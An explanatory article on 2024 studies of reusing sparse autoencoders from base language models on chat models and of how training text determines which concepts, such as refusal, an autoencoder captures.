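# Reusing sparse autoencoders across models and datasets: the 2024 studies by Kissane, Krzyzanowski, Conmy and Nanda

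## Sparse autoencoders and two ways of reusing one

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers use to interpret the internal activity of a language model. The model turns text into long lists of numbers that are hard to interpret one by one. An SAE rewrites each list as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, and many of those entries correspond to something a person can name, such as Python code or mathematical notation. Training an SAE takes a lot of computation, so it is useful to know whether an existing one still works after someone changes the model, or on a different kind of text.

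Connor Kissane, Robert Krzyzanowski, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda published two short reports on reusing sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in 2024. In the first, published on 18 July, they found that an SAE trained on a base model mostly works on the chat version of that model, with exceptions. In the second, *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, published on 7 November, they found that whether an SAE captures a concept such as refusal depends largely on the text it was trained on. They posted both on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, and described them as interim reports of preliminary results.

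Kissane ran nearly all the experiments and wrote both reports, while Conmy and Nanda advised. According to a profile by MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, Conmy is on the same Google DeepMind interpretability team as Nanda. The group had worked together before. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues published *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* in June 2024, and MATS lists Kissane and Krzyzanowski as fellows on that paper.

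### What an SAE does

Most current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. The text is split into tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model keeps a vector for each token, and each layer reads that vector and adds to it. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. Halfway through the stack, these vectors contain what the model has computed so far about the tokens and their context, and they are the only input to the later layers.

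An SAE usually covers a single layer. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) point out in *ReSAE* that this can waste capacity, because the residual stream carries information forward and SAEs at different depths can represent the same content. Kissane and colleagues used one middle layer of each model in both reports.

Researchers usually expect a dictionary to help because of the superposition hypothesis. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) describe it as the hypothesis that a model with a vector of $n$ numbers represents far more than $n$ concepts, each as a direction in the space of possible vectors. The directions overlap, but only a few concepts are active at once, so the interference stays small. Rajamanoharan and colleagues add that the method could be useful even if the hypothesis is false, provided the decomposition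 is faithful and people can read it.

Both 2024 reports follow a recipe from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Write $x$ for the residual-stream vector at one token. An encoder turns it into a list of strengths:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e)$$

Here $W_e$ and $b_e$ are learned weights, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The list has one strength for each entry in the dictionary. Each entry, or latent, also has a direction $d_i$, and a decoder adds up the directions in proportion to their strengths:

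$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The result $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of $x$. Most strengths are zero on most tokens. The SAEs in the November report, for example, have 32,768 latents each, and an average token activates between 50 and 80 of them. To find out what a latent stands for, researchers typically collect the passages where it is strongest and look for what those passages have in common.

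Training adjusts the weights to minimise a loss, averaged over a large sample of activations:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert_2$$

The squared distance penalises poor reconstruction. The sum penalises the total strength of the active latents, which pushes most of them to zero, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how much reconstruction error to accept for a sparser description. The penalty uses total strength instead of the more natural count of active latents because the count changes in whole steps and so provides no useful gradient for training. Each strength is multiplied by the length $\lVert d_i \rVert_2$ because otherwise the SAE could halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every strength and doubling the length of every $d_i$.

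The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate how strong latents are, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose a single latent has a direction of length 1 and a correct strength of 1, and $\lambda = 1$. The loss is then $(1 - f)^2 + f$, which is lowest at $f = 1/2$, so the trained SAE's estimate is half the true strength. Rajamanoharan and colleagues designed their gated SAE to avoid this by determining which latents are active separately from estimating how strong they are. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) dropped the penalty and kept only the $k$ strongest latents on each token, a design called TopK. Kissane and colleagues used the plain version with the penalty, and they say they do not know whether their November results hold for the newer designs.

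The loss is an average over the training text and does not measure whether latents are meaningful. A latent for something that rarely occurs in that text does little to lower the loss, so the choice of text could matter as much as the choice of model.

### How researchers score an SAE

L0 is the average number of latents active per token, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. Explained variance measures the reconstruction. It compares the SAE's squared error with the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar{x}$:

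$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and one that is worse than guessing the average scores below zero. The two measures pull against each other. Anthropic trained SAEs with 131,072 latents on the residual stream of a small four-layer model, and raising $\lambda$ had this effect:

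| $\lambda$ | L0 | Normalised squared error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82 | 0.095 | 95.7% |
| 5 | 33 | 0.163 | 90.4% |
| 10 | 9 | 0.255 | 83.9% |

An SAE's reconstruction score is therefore hard to interpret without its L0. Small differences in L0 can also be misleading. Anthropic found cases where training for twice as long with half as many latents lowered L0 by 30% but changed the error by less than 1%.

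The last column of the table shows how the SAE's reconstruction affects the model's predictions. A reconstruction can be close to the original vector and still lack the part that later layers need. To check, researchers run the language model, replace the residual stream at one layer with the reconstruction, and let the remaining layers finish. They then measure the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens. The increase in loss caused by the replacement is the added loss, which the 2024 reports call "CE delta".

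Many papers turn the added loss into a percentage called loss recovered. For this they need a third run, in which they replace the activations with zeros:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{\text{loss with SAE} - \text{clean loss}}{\text{loss with zeros} - \text{clean loss}}$$

Suppose a model has a clean loss of 2.0, which rises to 10.0 with the activations zeroed and 2.2 with the SAE inserted. The SAE adds 0.2 to the loss, compared with 8.0 from zeroing the activations, so it recovers 97.5% of the loss.

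That score is further from perfect than it sounds. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability (strictly, a geometric mean) of about 13.5% on the correct token, and a loss of 2.2 to 11.1%. An SAE that raised the loss to 2.8 would cut the probability to 6.1%, less than half the original, and would still score 90%.

Even a mediocre SAE looks good when the baseline is setting the residual stream to zero. The residual stream carries everything the model has computed up to that layer, so zeroing it erases all of that computation. In the July report, Kissane and colleagues set the residual stream to zero at the middle layer of Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and its loss rose to 10.37. That is the natural logarithm of 32,000, the size of Mistral's vocabulary, so it is the loss of a model that gives every token the same probability.

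Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, and it recovered 98.2% of the loss. Yet with the SAE in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Gao and colleagues prefer to report that compute figure, and Kissane and colleagues acknowledge in the July report that reporting it would have made their evaluation more thorough.

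Researchers have not agreed on which baseline to use. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses average activations instead of zeros, on the grounds that zeros push the network far outside its normal range and exaggerate the damage. If that baseline gave a loss of 6.0 in the example above, the same SAE would score 95%. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) keeps the zeros. Percentages from different papers may therefore not be comparable. The added loss is safer to compare, at least between SAEs tested on the same model and text, and both 2024 reports give it.

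These measures don't show whether the latents mean anything. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an SAE with unlimited latents assigns a separate one to every possible activation. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent per token, but reveal no structure. An average over thousands of ordinary tokens also can't show whether the dictionary has a latent for a particular concept, so Kissane and colleagues built separate tests for this in the November report.

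### Why reuse mattered

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Developers make a chat model by fine-tuning a base model (training it further) on examples of instructions and good responses, and usually on human preferences as well. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Drift* that chat models also rely on templates, which are fixed markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. A base model may have many fine-tuned versions, and developers keep making new ones.

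Each of them would need its own SAEs if existing ones could not be reused. Kissane and colleagues trained each SAE for one layer of Mistral-7B on about 800 million tokens, and the language model has to process every token before the SAE can learn from it. Gao and colleagues used 40 billion tokens for their GPT-4 SAE. In July, Kissane and colleagues worried that training a new set after every round of fine-tuning might be prohibitively expensive. In November, they said that the larger hope behind the work, a general tool that one could train once and then apply to any interpretability task, now looked much less likely. Cost still matters because researchers still use SAEs, which Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) called a valuable tool in June 2026.

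Fine-tuning a base model into a chat model changes its weights but normally leaves its layers and the length of its vectors unchanged, so an SAE trained on one will accept activations from the other. Only an experiment can show whether the SAE's directions still fit. Models of different sizes have vectors of different lengths, so an SAE can't be reused directly between them. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) learned a linear map (plus a constant shift) between the residual streams of a small and a large model, then used it to transfer an SAE's weights as a starting point for further training.

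### Changing the model and changing the text

An SAE's training data depends on which model produces the activations and which text that model is run on. The 2024 reports took text from the Pile, which is mostly web pages, books and code, and from LMSYS-Chat-1M, which contains one million chatbot conversations. With two models and two datasets there are four possible SAEs, and the table shows which ones were trained for each report.

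| Training text | Activations from the base model | Activations from the chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Web text (the Pile) | July and November | July and November |
| Chat text (LMSYS-Chat-1M) | November | November |

The July report covers only the top row. For three pairs of models (Mistral-7B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma v1 2B, each with its chat version), the team trained one SAE on the base model and one on the chat model, both on the Pile. They then ran each SAE, unchanged, on the other model's activations. This tests transfer between models while keeping the training text the same.

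The November report mostly compares the two cells in the right-hand column. Both use Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, but one SAE learned from the Pile and the other from chatbot conversations. This tests dataset dependence, or how the training text affects which concepts an SAE captures. The team then trained two more SAEs on the base version of Qwen, filling in the left-hand column, to test whether the model or the text mattered more. The two reports are harder to compare because in November the team wrapped the Pile passages in Qwen's chat template, as if each were an instruction, whereas in July they left them plain.

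Kissane and colleagues warn readers of the November report not to confuse it with the July one, which is easy to do. The July report tests transfer, meaning whether the directions an SAE learned from the base model still describe the chat model's activations. The November report tests whether the SAE's dictionary contains the concepts a user cares about. An SAE can pass the first test and fail the second if those concepts rarely came up in the web text it was trained on.

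People often change the model and the dataset at once, for example by downloading an SAE trained on a base model run on web text and applying it to a chat model in conversation. Galichin and colleagues later separated the two changes. They trained SAEs on base models run on web text, tested them on the same base models run on chat text, and then switched to the chat models.

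## Reusing a base model's autoencoder on its chat version

### The swap on Mistral-7B

Kissane and colleagues gave the most detail for Mistral-7B, where each SAE has about 131,000 latents and takes its input from layer 16, in the middle of the model. They scored all four combinations of SAE and model on 50,000 to 100,000 tokens of the Pile, leaving out a few activations with unusually large norms (vector lengths).

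| SAE trained on | Tested on | L0 | Explained variance | Added loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 95 | 68.1% | 0.12 | 98.71% |
| Chat | Base | 72 | 52.6% | 0.28 | 96.82% |
| Chat | Chat | 101 | 69.2% | 0.08 | 99.01% |
| Base | Chat | 126 | 60.9% | 0.10 | 98.85% |

The last two rows matter most for reusing a base SAE on a chat model. The base SAE adds 0.10 to the chat model's loss and the SAE trained for that model adds 0.08, so they worsen its predictions about equally. The base SAE's reconstruction is clearly worse, explaining 60.9% of the variance against 69.2%. It also uses about a quarter more latents, so the gap would probably be wider at equal sparsity. The losses can be similar despite the worse reconstruction if the part of the activation that the base SAE misses has little effect on next-token predictions for ordinary web text.

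The report's summary says that base SAEs transfer surprisingly well to chat models, "and vice versa", but the chat SAE did much worse on the base model than the base SAE did on the chat model. On the base model, the chat SAE adds 0.28 to the loss, more than twice the 0.12 that the base model's own SAE adds. This lowers the typical probability of the correct token by 24%, compared with 11%. The difference looks small when measured by loss recovered, which is 96.82% for the chat SAE and 98.71% for the base SAE. Sparsity may account for some of the difference, because the chat SAE activates only 72 latents per token on the base model's activations. Still, if the two models' activations were nearly interchangeable, one would expect the two swaps to work about equally well.

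The team found similar results for Qwen 1.5 0.5B. They then tested the Mistral SAEs on the chat model's own replies. The chat model answered about 50 instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset, always choosing its most probable next token, and the team inserted each SAE only at the reply tokens. Without an SAE, the chat model's loss on these replies is 0.16. The chat SAE adds 0.30 and the base SAE adds 0.33, so the typical probability of the correct token drops from 85% to 63% with the chat SAE and 61% with the base SAE. Both SAEs still recover more than 97% of the loss.

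The base SAE again performs nearly as well as the chat SAE, but both perform poorly on replies. The chat SAE added 0.08 to the loss on the Pile and 0.30 on replies, where the base SAE added only 0.03 more than the chat SAE. Both SAEs were trained on web text, and Kissane and colleagues suggested that some training on instructions might help. These effect sizes are rough because the sample is small and any disturbance can raise the loss more when a model predicts its own output with high confidence.

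On the users' instructions, the base SAE left the loss unchanged and the chat SAE lowered it by 0.08. The team warned against reading much into this, because developers don't train chat models to predict what users write. The base SAE did much worse on explained variance, which does not have this problem, scoring 52.3% against the chat SAE's 62.6%.

### Large activations and Gemma v1 2B

The team left out activations from the few tokens where the residual stream's norm is far larger than usual. For Mistral-7B they set the cutoff at about three times the average norm, and roughly 0.2% of tokens exceeded it in each version of the model. More than half of these were the marker that opens every text, and nearly all the rest were newlines and paragraph symbols. In Gemma v1 2B, all the excluded tokens were opening markers. In the chat version of Qwen, 71% were tokens other than the opening marker,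 always among the first ten positions.

Each SAE failed to reconstruct the large activations when they came from the other model. These activations are rare, but a transformer's later tokens draw on the vectors at earlier positions, so an error at the start of a text can spread through the rest of it. When the team stopped filtering out the large activations, the base SAE's added loss on the Mistral chat model rose from 0.10 to 0.14, its explained variance fell from 60.9% to 32.2%, and its mean squared error rose from 1,327 to 724,350. The chat SAE's added loss stayed at 0.08. Kissane and colleagues thought the large activations were rare enough to say that the SAEs mostly transfer, though they did not consider filtering an ideal solution. They later fixed the problem by training the base SAE on another 5 million tokens.

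Gemma v1 2B was a more serious exception, because the SAEs did not transfer even with the large activations removed. The team credits Tom Lieberum with finding that the weights of its base and chat versions differ more than is usual for fine-tuned models. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on one failed pair out of three, and the size of a change in weights doesn't show which directions in the residual stream it affects.

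Transfer worked better in the next generation of Gemma. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), Farrell, Lau and Conmy took an SAE trained on the Gemma 2 2B base model and measured an added loss of 0.863 on that model and 0.886 on its chat version. The small difference means the SAE transfers almost perfectly, but it performs poorly on both models. An added loss of 0.86 cuts the typical probability of the correct token by more than half.

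### Later tests

Fine-tuning can also specialise a model in a subject instead of turning it into a chatbot. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* (2024), a course project that used publicly available SAEs, Kutsyk, Mencattini and Florea studied a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned on mathematics and a version of Gemma v1 2B fine-tuned on Python code. They first measured the cosine similarity between the base and fine-tuned activations on the same tokens, where 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. Then they applied the base SAE to both the base and fine-tuned models, filtering out large activations as Kissane and colleagues had done.

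| | Mistral-7B, mathematics | Gemma v1 2B, Python |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of activations | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Added loss on the base model | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| Added loss on the fine-tuned model | 0.16 | 4.21 |
| Explained variance on the base model | 68% | 97% |
| Explained variance on the fine-tuned model | 58% | −1,027% |

The Mistral SAE works almost as well on the chat model as on the base model, while the Gemma SAE's squared error on its chat model is about eleven times the error from always guessing the average activation. Almost half of the Gemma SAE's latents were never active on the sample of base-model activations, but nearly all of those were active on the chat model's.

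The Python training doesn't explain this failure. As Kutsyk and colleagues point out, the Gemma fine-tune started from the chat model, so two rounds of training separate it from the base model, and Kissane and colleagues had already found that the SAE fails after the first. Kutsyk and colleagues suggest that measuring the similarity of activations could predict, with little compute, whether an SAE will transfer. Their two cases aren't enough to establish that, because they also differ in model, layer and subject. They also tested each SAE on its original training text, so their results don't show how the Mistral SAE would do on mathematics, which is what people would use that model for.

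Kutsyk and colleagues also compared about 1,000 individual latents per SAE, correlating each latent's activation strengths on the base model with its strengths on the fine-tuned model across the same tokens. The average correlation was 0.96 for Mistral and 0.39 for Gemma. But about a tenth of the Gemma latents scored above 0.8, so some latents may keep their meaning even when the SAE as a whole no longer works. They did not check this by reading the passages that activate those latents.

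Galichin and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests. They used SAEs for six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, at about 35%, 55% and 75% of each model's depth. Each SAE was trained on 2 billion tokens of web text. Switching the test text from web pages to chatbot conversations increased the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3%. SAEs trained directly on the chat models, using conversations, did about 9% better despite having a quarter as much training data.

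In these results, as in the Mistral replies, changing the text lowers the SAE's performance more than changing the model does. The size of each effect is less certain, because Galichin and colleagues did not test the chat models on web text. Kissane and colleagues did, and changing only the model lowered the base SAE's explained variance by 7 points on Mistral-7B. The Qwen2.5 SAEs hardly got worse under either change. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in the Qwen2.5 base models' training data. If they are right, transfer may be easier for base models trained on a lot of chat.

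The July report covered only middle layers, and Galichin and colleagues did not test the last layer of any model. *Llama Scope* (2024) trained SAEs on every layer of the Llama-3.1-8B base model, ran them on the chat version with about 4,000 real conversations, and found no significant deterioration except at the last layer. At one middle layer, the added loss was lower on the chat model (0.090) than on the base model (0.162). The paper cautions that this does not necessarily mean the SAE fits the chat model better, since predictions in chat may be less sensitive to errors. The lower loss on the chat model is the opposite of what happened with the Mistral replies, so it is risky to compare added loss across different kinds of text.

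In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a different type of model, the diffusion language model Dream-7B. It starts from masked text and fills in the tokens over many steps instead of writing from left to right. They trained SAEs with identical settings on its base and instruction-tuned versions at six depths. On the instruction-tuned model, the two sets were almost indistinguishable at the first five depths. At the deepest layer, the base SAE raised the loss much more than the instruction-tuned SAE, and the gap also appeared when the model generated its own replies.

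*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (November 2026) reports a similar result. A base SAE for the last layer of Qwen3-1.7B explained only 50% of the variance on the chat version, which the paper calls marginal. Fine-tuning may not explain all of that shortfall, because an SAE can also fit the last layer of its own base model badly. Even so, an intervention using the SAE's latents changed the model's behaviour in all 30 cases tried, so some latents can be useful even when the reconstruction is mediocre. The last layer may be a special case because its output goes almost directly into the choice of the next token, which fine-tuning is meant to change.

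Researchers now routinely reuse base SAEs. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model and applied it to conversations with fine-tuned versions. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) cites the July report and a later confirmation on Gemma 2 9B as its reason for using base SAEs on that model's chat version. It applies them at all 42 layers. Alibaba's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides SAEs for seven Qwen models, six of which are base models.

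*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains new SAEs on the chat versions of Qwen3 instead of reusing base-model SAEs, on the grounds that the chat versions are closer to what people use. However, it trains them on educational web pages. The results of Galichin and colleagues suggest that this removes the smaller source of error, the difference between the base and chat models, but leaves the larger one, the difference between the training text and chat data.

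### Why transfer works

Kissane and colleagues took their results as suggestive evidence that the residual streams of base and chat models are often extremely similar. If fine-tuning barely changes the activations, an SAE trained on one model will fit the other. The similarities of 0.96 and 0.67 that Kutsyk and colleagues measured are consistent with this explanation.

Galichin and colleagues argue that it is incomplete. They ran the base and chat versions of each model on the same web text and picked out the tokens where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13.0% of tokens at the early layers, 17.1% at the middle layers and 12.7% at the late ones (medians across the six models). If similarity were the whole explanation, a base SAE should do badly on these tokens. To find out, they compared the SAE's error with the distance between the two activations:

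$$\text{explained ratio} = \frac{\lVert x_{\text{chat}} - \text{SAE}(x_{\text{chat}}) \rVert^2}{\lVert x_{\text{chat}} - x_{\text{base}} \rVert^2}$$

An SAE that turned every chat activation back into its base counterpart would score 1. The actual scores were between 0.3 and 0.7, so the SAE captures part of what fine-tuning changed. However, the selection of tokens makes a low score easier to get. For two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.9, the squared distance is 20% of the squared length, and it grows as the similarity falls. An SAE with an error of 10% would therefore score 0.5 or lower on every selected token.

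Their second ratio divides the number of latents active on both versions of a token by the number active on at least one. It was between 0.1 and 0.5. Each of their SAEs activates 100 latents per token, so the two versions shared between about 18 and 67 of them. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift. They argue that fine-tuning mostly makes existing features active in new contexts and creates few new ones. They support this with an experiment on refusal, in which they steered a chat model using latents from a base SAE.

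The first ratio shows that similarity can't be the whole explanation. The second is harder to interpret because they calculated it only for the tokens that diverged. Some turnover is expected whenever an activation changes, because latents near the cutoff drop out and others replace them. Without a figure for ordinary tokens, we can't tell how much of the turnover is unusual. The activations were similar on the other 83–87% of tokens, so Kissane and colleagues' explanation may well be right for most text.

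Neither ratio shows that fine-tuning creates no new concepts. A base SAE can only describe a chat model using directions it learned from the base model, so anything new ends up in the reconstruction error. The same limit applies to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, which Galichin and colleagues cite in support. The paper reports features for a "misaligned persona" that already exist in the base model and become stronger after fine-tuning on harmful data. The search used a base SAE, so it could not have found a feature that the base model lacked.

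The crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a variant of the SAE designed to look for such features. It learns a single dictionary for both models. Each latent has one strength $f_j$, shared by the two models, and a direction for each model, $d_j^{\text{base}}$ and $d_j^{\text{chat}}$. If the base direction shrinks to zero length, the latent contributes only to the chat model's reconstruction. Lindsey and colleagues interpreted such latents as concepts introduced by fine-tuning.

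Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), a group that also includes Nanda, showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that many of these latents are artefacts of the training loss. The original crosscoder has a sparsity penalty like that of a plain SAE, applied to both directions:

$$\lambda \sum_j f_j(x) \left( \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert_2 + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert_2 \right)$$

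This can erase a direction that the base model uses. Suppose $\lambda = 1$, the strength is fixed at 1, and the concept contributes a vector of length 0.4 to the base model's activation. If the base direction has length $b$, the loss is $(0.4 - b)^2 + b$, which is lowest at $b = 0$. The crosscoder then sets the latent's base direction to zero, so the latent looks exclusive to the chat model. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage. In the other artefact, latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents a shared concept with one latent for the chat model and a different combination of latents for the base model.

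They tested for both on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B by measuring how much of each supposedly chat-only latent they could find in the base model's reconstruction and in its error. Most of the 3,176 latents that the original crosscoder marked as chat-only failed. They then trained a crosscoder that keeps only the strongest latents across each batch and has no penalty on length. Most of its chat-only latents passed, including those for harmful requests, false statements by the user, and questions about the model's own emotions.

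These latents also affect behaviour. Minder and colleagues added the chat-only contributions to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and compared the predictions with those of the unmodified chat model. Near the start of a reply, where the two models differ most, the half of the latents ranked most specific to chat closed 50% of the gap in predictions, compared with 6% for the other half.

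So fine-tuning adds something the base model lacks on the same text, but this does not refute feature drift. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become active in new contexts. To tell them apart, someone would have to look for each chat-only direction in the base model on other kinds of text.

Their results suggest that tests on web text miss many of the differences. About 40% of the chat-only latents are active mainly on chat-template tokens. The main July comparison used no template, and Galichin and colleagues paired their activations on ordinary web text, so neither test covered those tokens.

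## How the training text decides which concepts are found

Web text can hide the differences between two models, and an SAE trained on it may also lack the latents that a user needs. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane and colleagues tested for such missing latents with their two SAEs for Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, one trained on the Pile and the other on LMSYS-Chat-1M. Both take input from layer 13 of 24, and the team trained them with identical settings on 400 million tokens each. They then scored both SAEs on 20 samples of each kind of text, with 2,048 tokens per sample.

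| SAE trained on | Tested on | L0 | Explained variance | Added loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat text | Chat text | 57 | 81.16% | 0.390 | 96.18% |
| The Pile | Chat text | 75 | 75.42% | 0.502 | 95.07% |
| The Pile | The Pile | 63 | 80.81% | 0.280 | 97.11% |
| Chat text | The Pile | 71 | 74.15% | 0.616 | 93.66% |

Each SAE outperforms the other on the kind of text it was trained on, but the gap on chat text is modest. There, the Pile SAE lowers the typical probability of the correct token by 39% and the chat-text SAE by 32%. The gap would probably be wider at equal sparsity, since the Pile SAE uses 75 latents per token and the chat-text SAE uses 57. Still, someone choosing on these scores might well pick the Pile SAE for general use, because it loses less on unfamiliar text.

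SAEs with similar scores can still have different dictionaries. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of training data and compared the resulting SAEs with reference SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. Reconstruction came close to the reference with far less data, while the latents were still changing. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of latents had a strict match in the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million.

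### Refusal as a known target

To check whether an SAE has captured a concept, researchers need a known direction to compare its latents with, which they lack for most concepts. Refusal is an exception because Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction in a chat model's activations largely controls whether it refuses a request. Researchers can compute that direction without an SAE, so they can use it as an independent reference.

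Kissane and colleagues computed it from 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. They took the activation at the last token of each prompt, just before the model's reply, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one:

$$r = \mathbb{E}[x_{\text{harm}}] - \mathbb{E}[x_{\text{safe}}]$$

They then ran the same activations through each SAE and subtracted the averages of the reconstructions. The decoder's constant $b_d$ cancels, which leaves

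$$\hat{r} = \sum_i \left( \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{harm}} - \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{safe}} \right) d_i$$

where $\bar{f}_i$ is the average strength of latent $i$ on each group. The reconstructed direction is therefore a weighted sum of the latents' directions, and each weight is the latent's mean difference in strength between harmful and harmless instructions.

The chat-text SAE's $\hat{r}$ had a clearly higher cosine similarity to $r$ and a lower relative error, $\lVert r - \hat{r} \rVert^2 / \lVert r \rVert^2$, which reflects length as well as angle. The team also trained an SAE on the users' instructions from LMSYS-Chat-1M, without the replies. It beat the Pile SAE on cosine similarity and many of the other tests, even though that dataset has just 100 million tokens.

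An accurate $\hat{r}$ would be of little help if it were spread over hundreds of latents, because nobody could read it. The team therefore measured how few latents each SAE needs. They scaled every $d_i$ to length 1 so that the mean differences were comparable, ranked the latents by the absolute size of those differences, and kept the top $k$. Then they discarded the original weights and used linear regression to find the coefficients that bring the sum closest to the true direction:

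$$\text{relative error}(k) = \min_{c_1, \dots, c_k} \frac{\lVert r - (c_1 d_1 + \dots + c_k d_k) \rVert^2}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

Because the coefficients are refitted, shrinkage does not increase an SAE's error. The error depends only on how closely a combination of the chosen directions can match $r$. With one latent, the error is 1 minus the squared cosine similarity between that latent's direction and $r$, so a similarity of 0.5 would leave an error of 75%.

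The Pile SAE needed more than 32 latents to beat a single latent from the chat-text SAE. That number depends partly on ranking the latents by mean difference. The Pile latent closest to the refusal direction $r$ is not among the top three, so a better selection might have required fewer. It would still have required more than one, because when the team compared $r$ with every latent in both dictionaries, the closest one in the chat-text SAE was much closer than any in the Pile SAE.

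For each SAE, the team then took the three latents with the largest mean differences and examined the passages that activated them most strongly in about 4 million tokens of chat text.

| SAE trained on | Mean difference | Where the latent is active |
|---|---|---|
| Chat text | 1.55 | Template markers at the end of a harmful request, before a refusal |
| Chat text | 0.92 | The same, often when the request involves sexual content |
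| Chat text | −0.79 | Template markers at the end of a harmless instruction |
| The Pile | 1.18 | Template markers, but often at the end of the assistant's reply |
| The Pile | 0.99 | Newlines and some template markers, often in text about chemistry |
| The Pile | −0.84 | Template markers at the end of a harmless instruction |

The chat-text latents form a coherent set, with two active before a refusal and one active when the model is not about to refuse. Of the Pile latents, only the negative one has an obvious connection to the task. Kissane and colleagues call these investigations shallow and say their interpretations might be flawed.

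The Pile latent closest to the refusal direction activates on or near words such as "bomb" and "terrorists". The team thinks it represents references to harm in general, which is a coarser concept than a harmful request that the model is about to refuse. In their tests, the closest latent from the chat-text SAE had a stronger effect on refusal than the closest one from the Pile SAE.

### The text mattered more than the model

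The Pile SAE did badly at this task even though the team had trained it on the chat model. The team also tested the two SAEs for the base version of Qwen on the chat model's refusal direction. It had trained these with the same tokens, settings and chat formatting, so their results show whether the right text can make up for the wrong model.

The base-model SAE trained on chat text reconstructed the refusal direction more accurately than the chat-model SAE trained on the Pile, and its closest latent was closer to that direction. This agrees with the later finding by Galichin and colleagues that changing the text generally worsened reconstruction more than changing the model did.

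One possible reason an SAE could learn about refusal from a model that nobody had trained to refuse is that LMSYS-Chat-1M contains replies from 25 chat models, some of which refuse harmful requests. A base model would predict that text better if it represented whether a refusal was likely to come next. Qwen's developers may also have included conversations in the base model's training data, as Galichin and colleagues suspect for the later Qwen2.5. If so, the result could be weaker for a base model trained on little or no chat.

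### Why rare concepts go missing

Kissane and colleagues attribute the difference to how often harmful requests occur in each dataset. Text about harmful things is fairly common on the web, but requests for an assistant's help with them are rare. An SAE with about 32,000 latents has to leave out many concepts. Suppose a latent for one concept would reduce the squared error by 10 wherever it was active, but would be active on only one token in a million. A latent for another concept would reduce the error by just 1, but on one token in 10,000. The second latent would lower the average loss ten times as much, so training is more likely to produce it.

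Harmful content is much more common in the chat data. In *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran the million conversations through OpenAI's moderation system, which flagged 54,427 of them. They expect the true number to be higher because the system misses a lot of harmful content. Of the flagged conversations, 33,968 contained sexual content, which may be why one of the top chat-text latents is often active on sexual requests. These counts include messages from the models as well as from users, so they only roughly measure how often people made harmful requests.

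Even a very large SAE can miss concepts that the model has learned. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites an example from Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list every London borough, but an SAE with 34 million latents had latents for only about 60% of them.

O'Neill and colleagues also trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and 9B on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers, and compared them with general-purpose GemmaScope SAEs of the same size. The medical SAEs explained roughly 15–20% more of the variance at every level of sparsity, and had latents for concepts as specific as infectious mononucleosis. The benefit of specialised text is therefore not limited to refusal, or to the plain SAE design, since these were JumpReLU SAEs, a newer type that learns a separate activation threshold for each latent. Some of the gain may come from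 format, however, because every medical example had the same layout.

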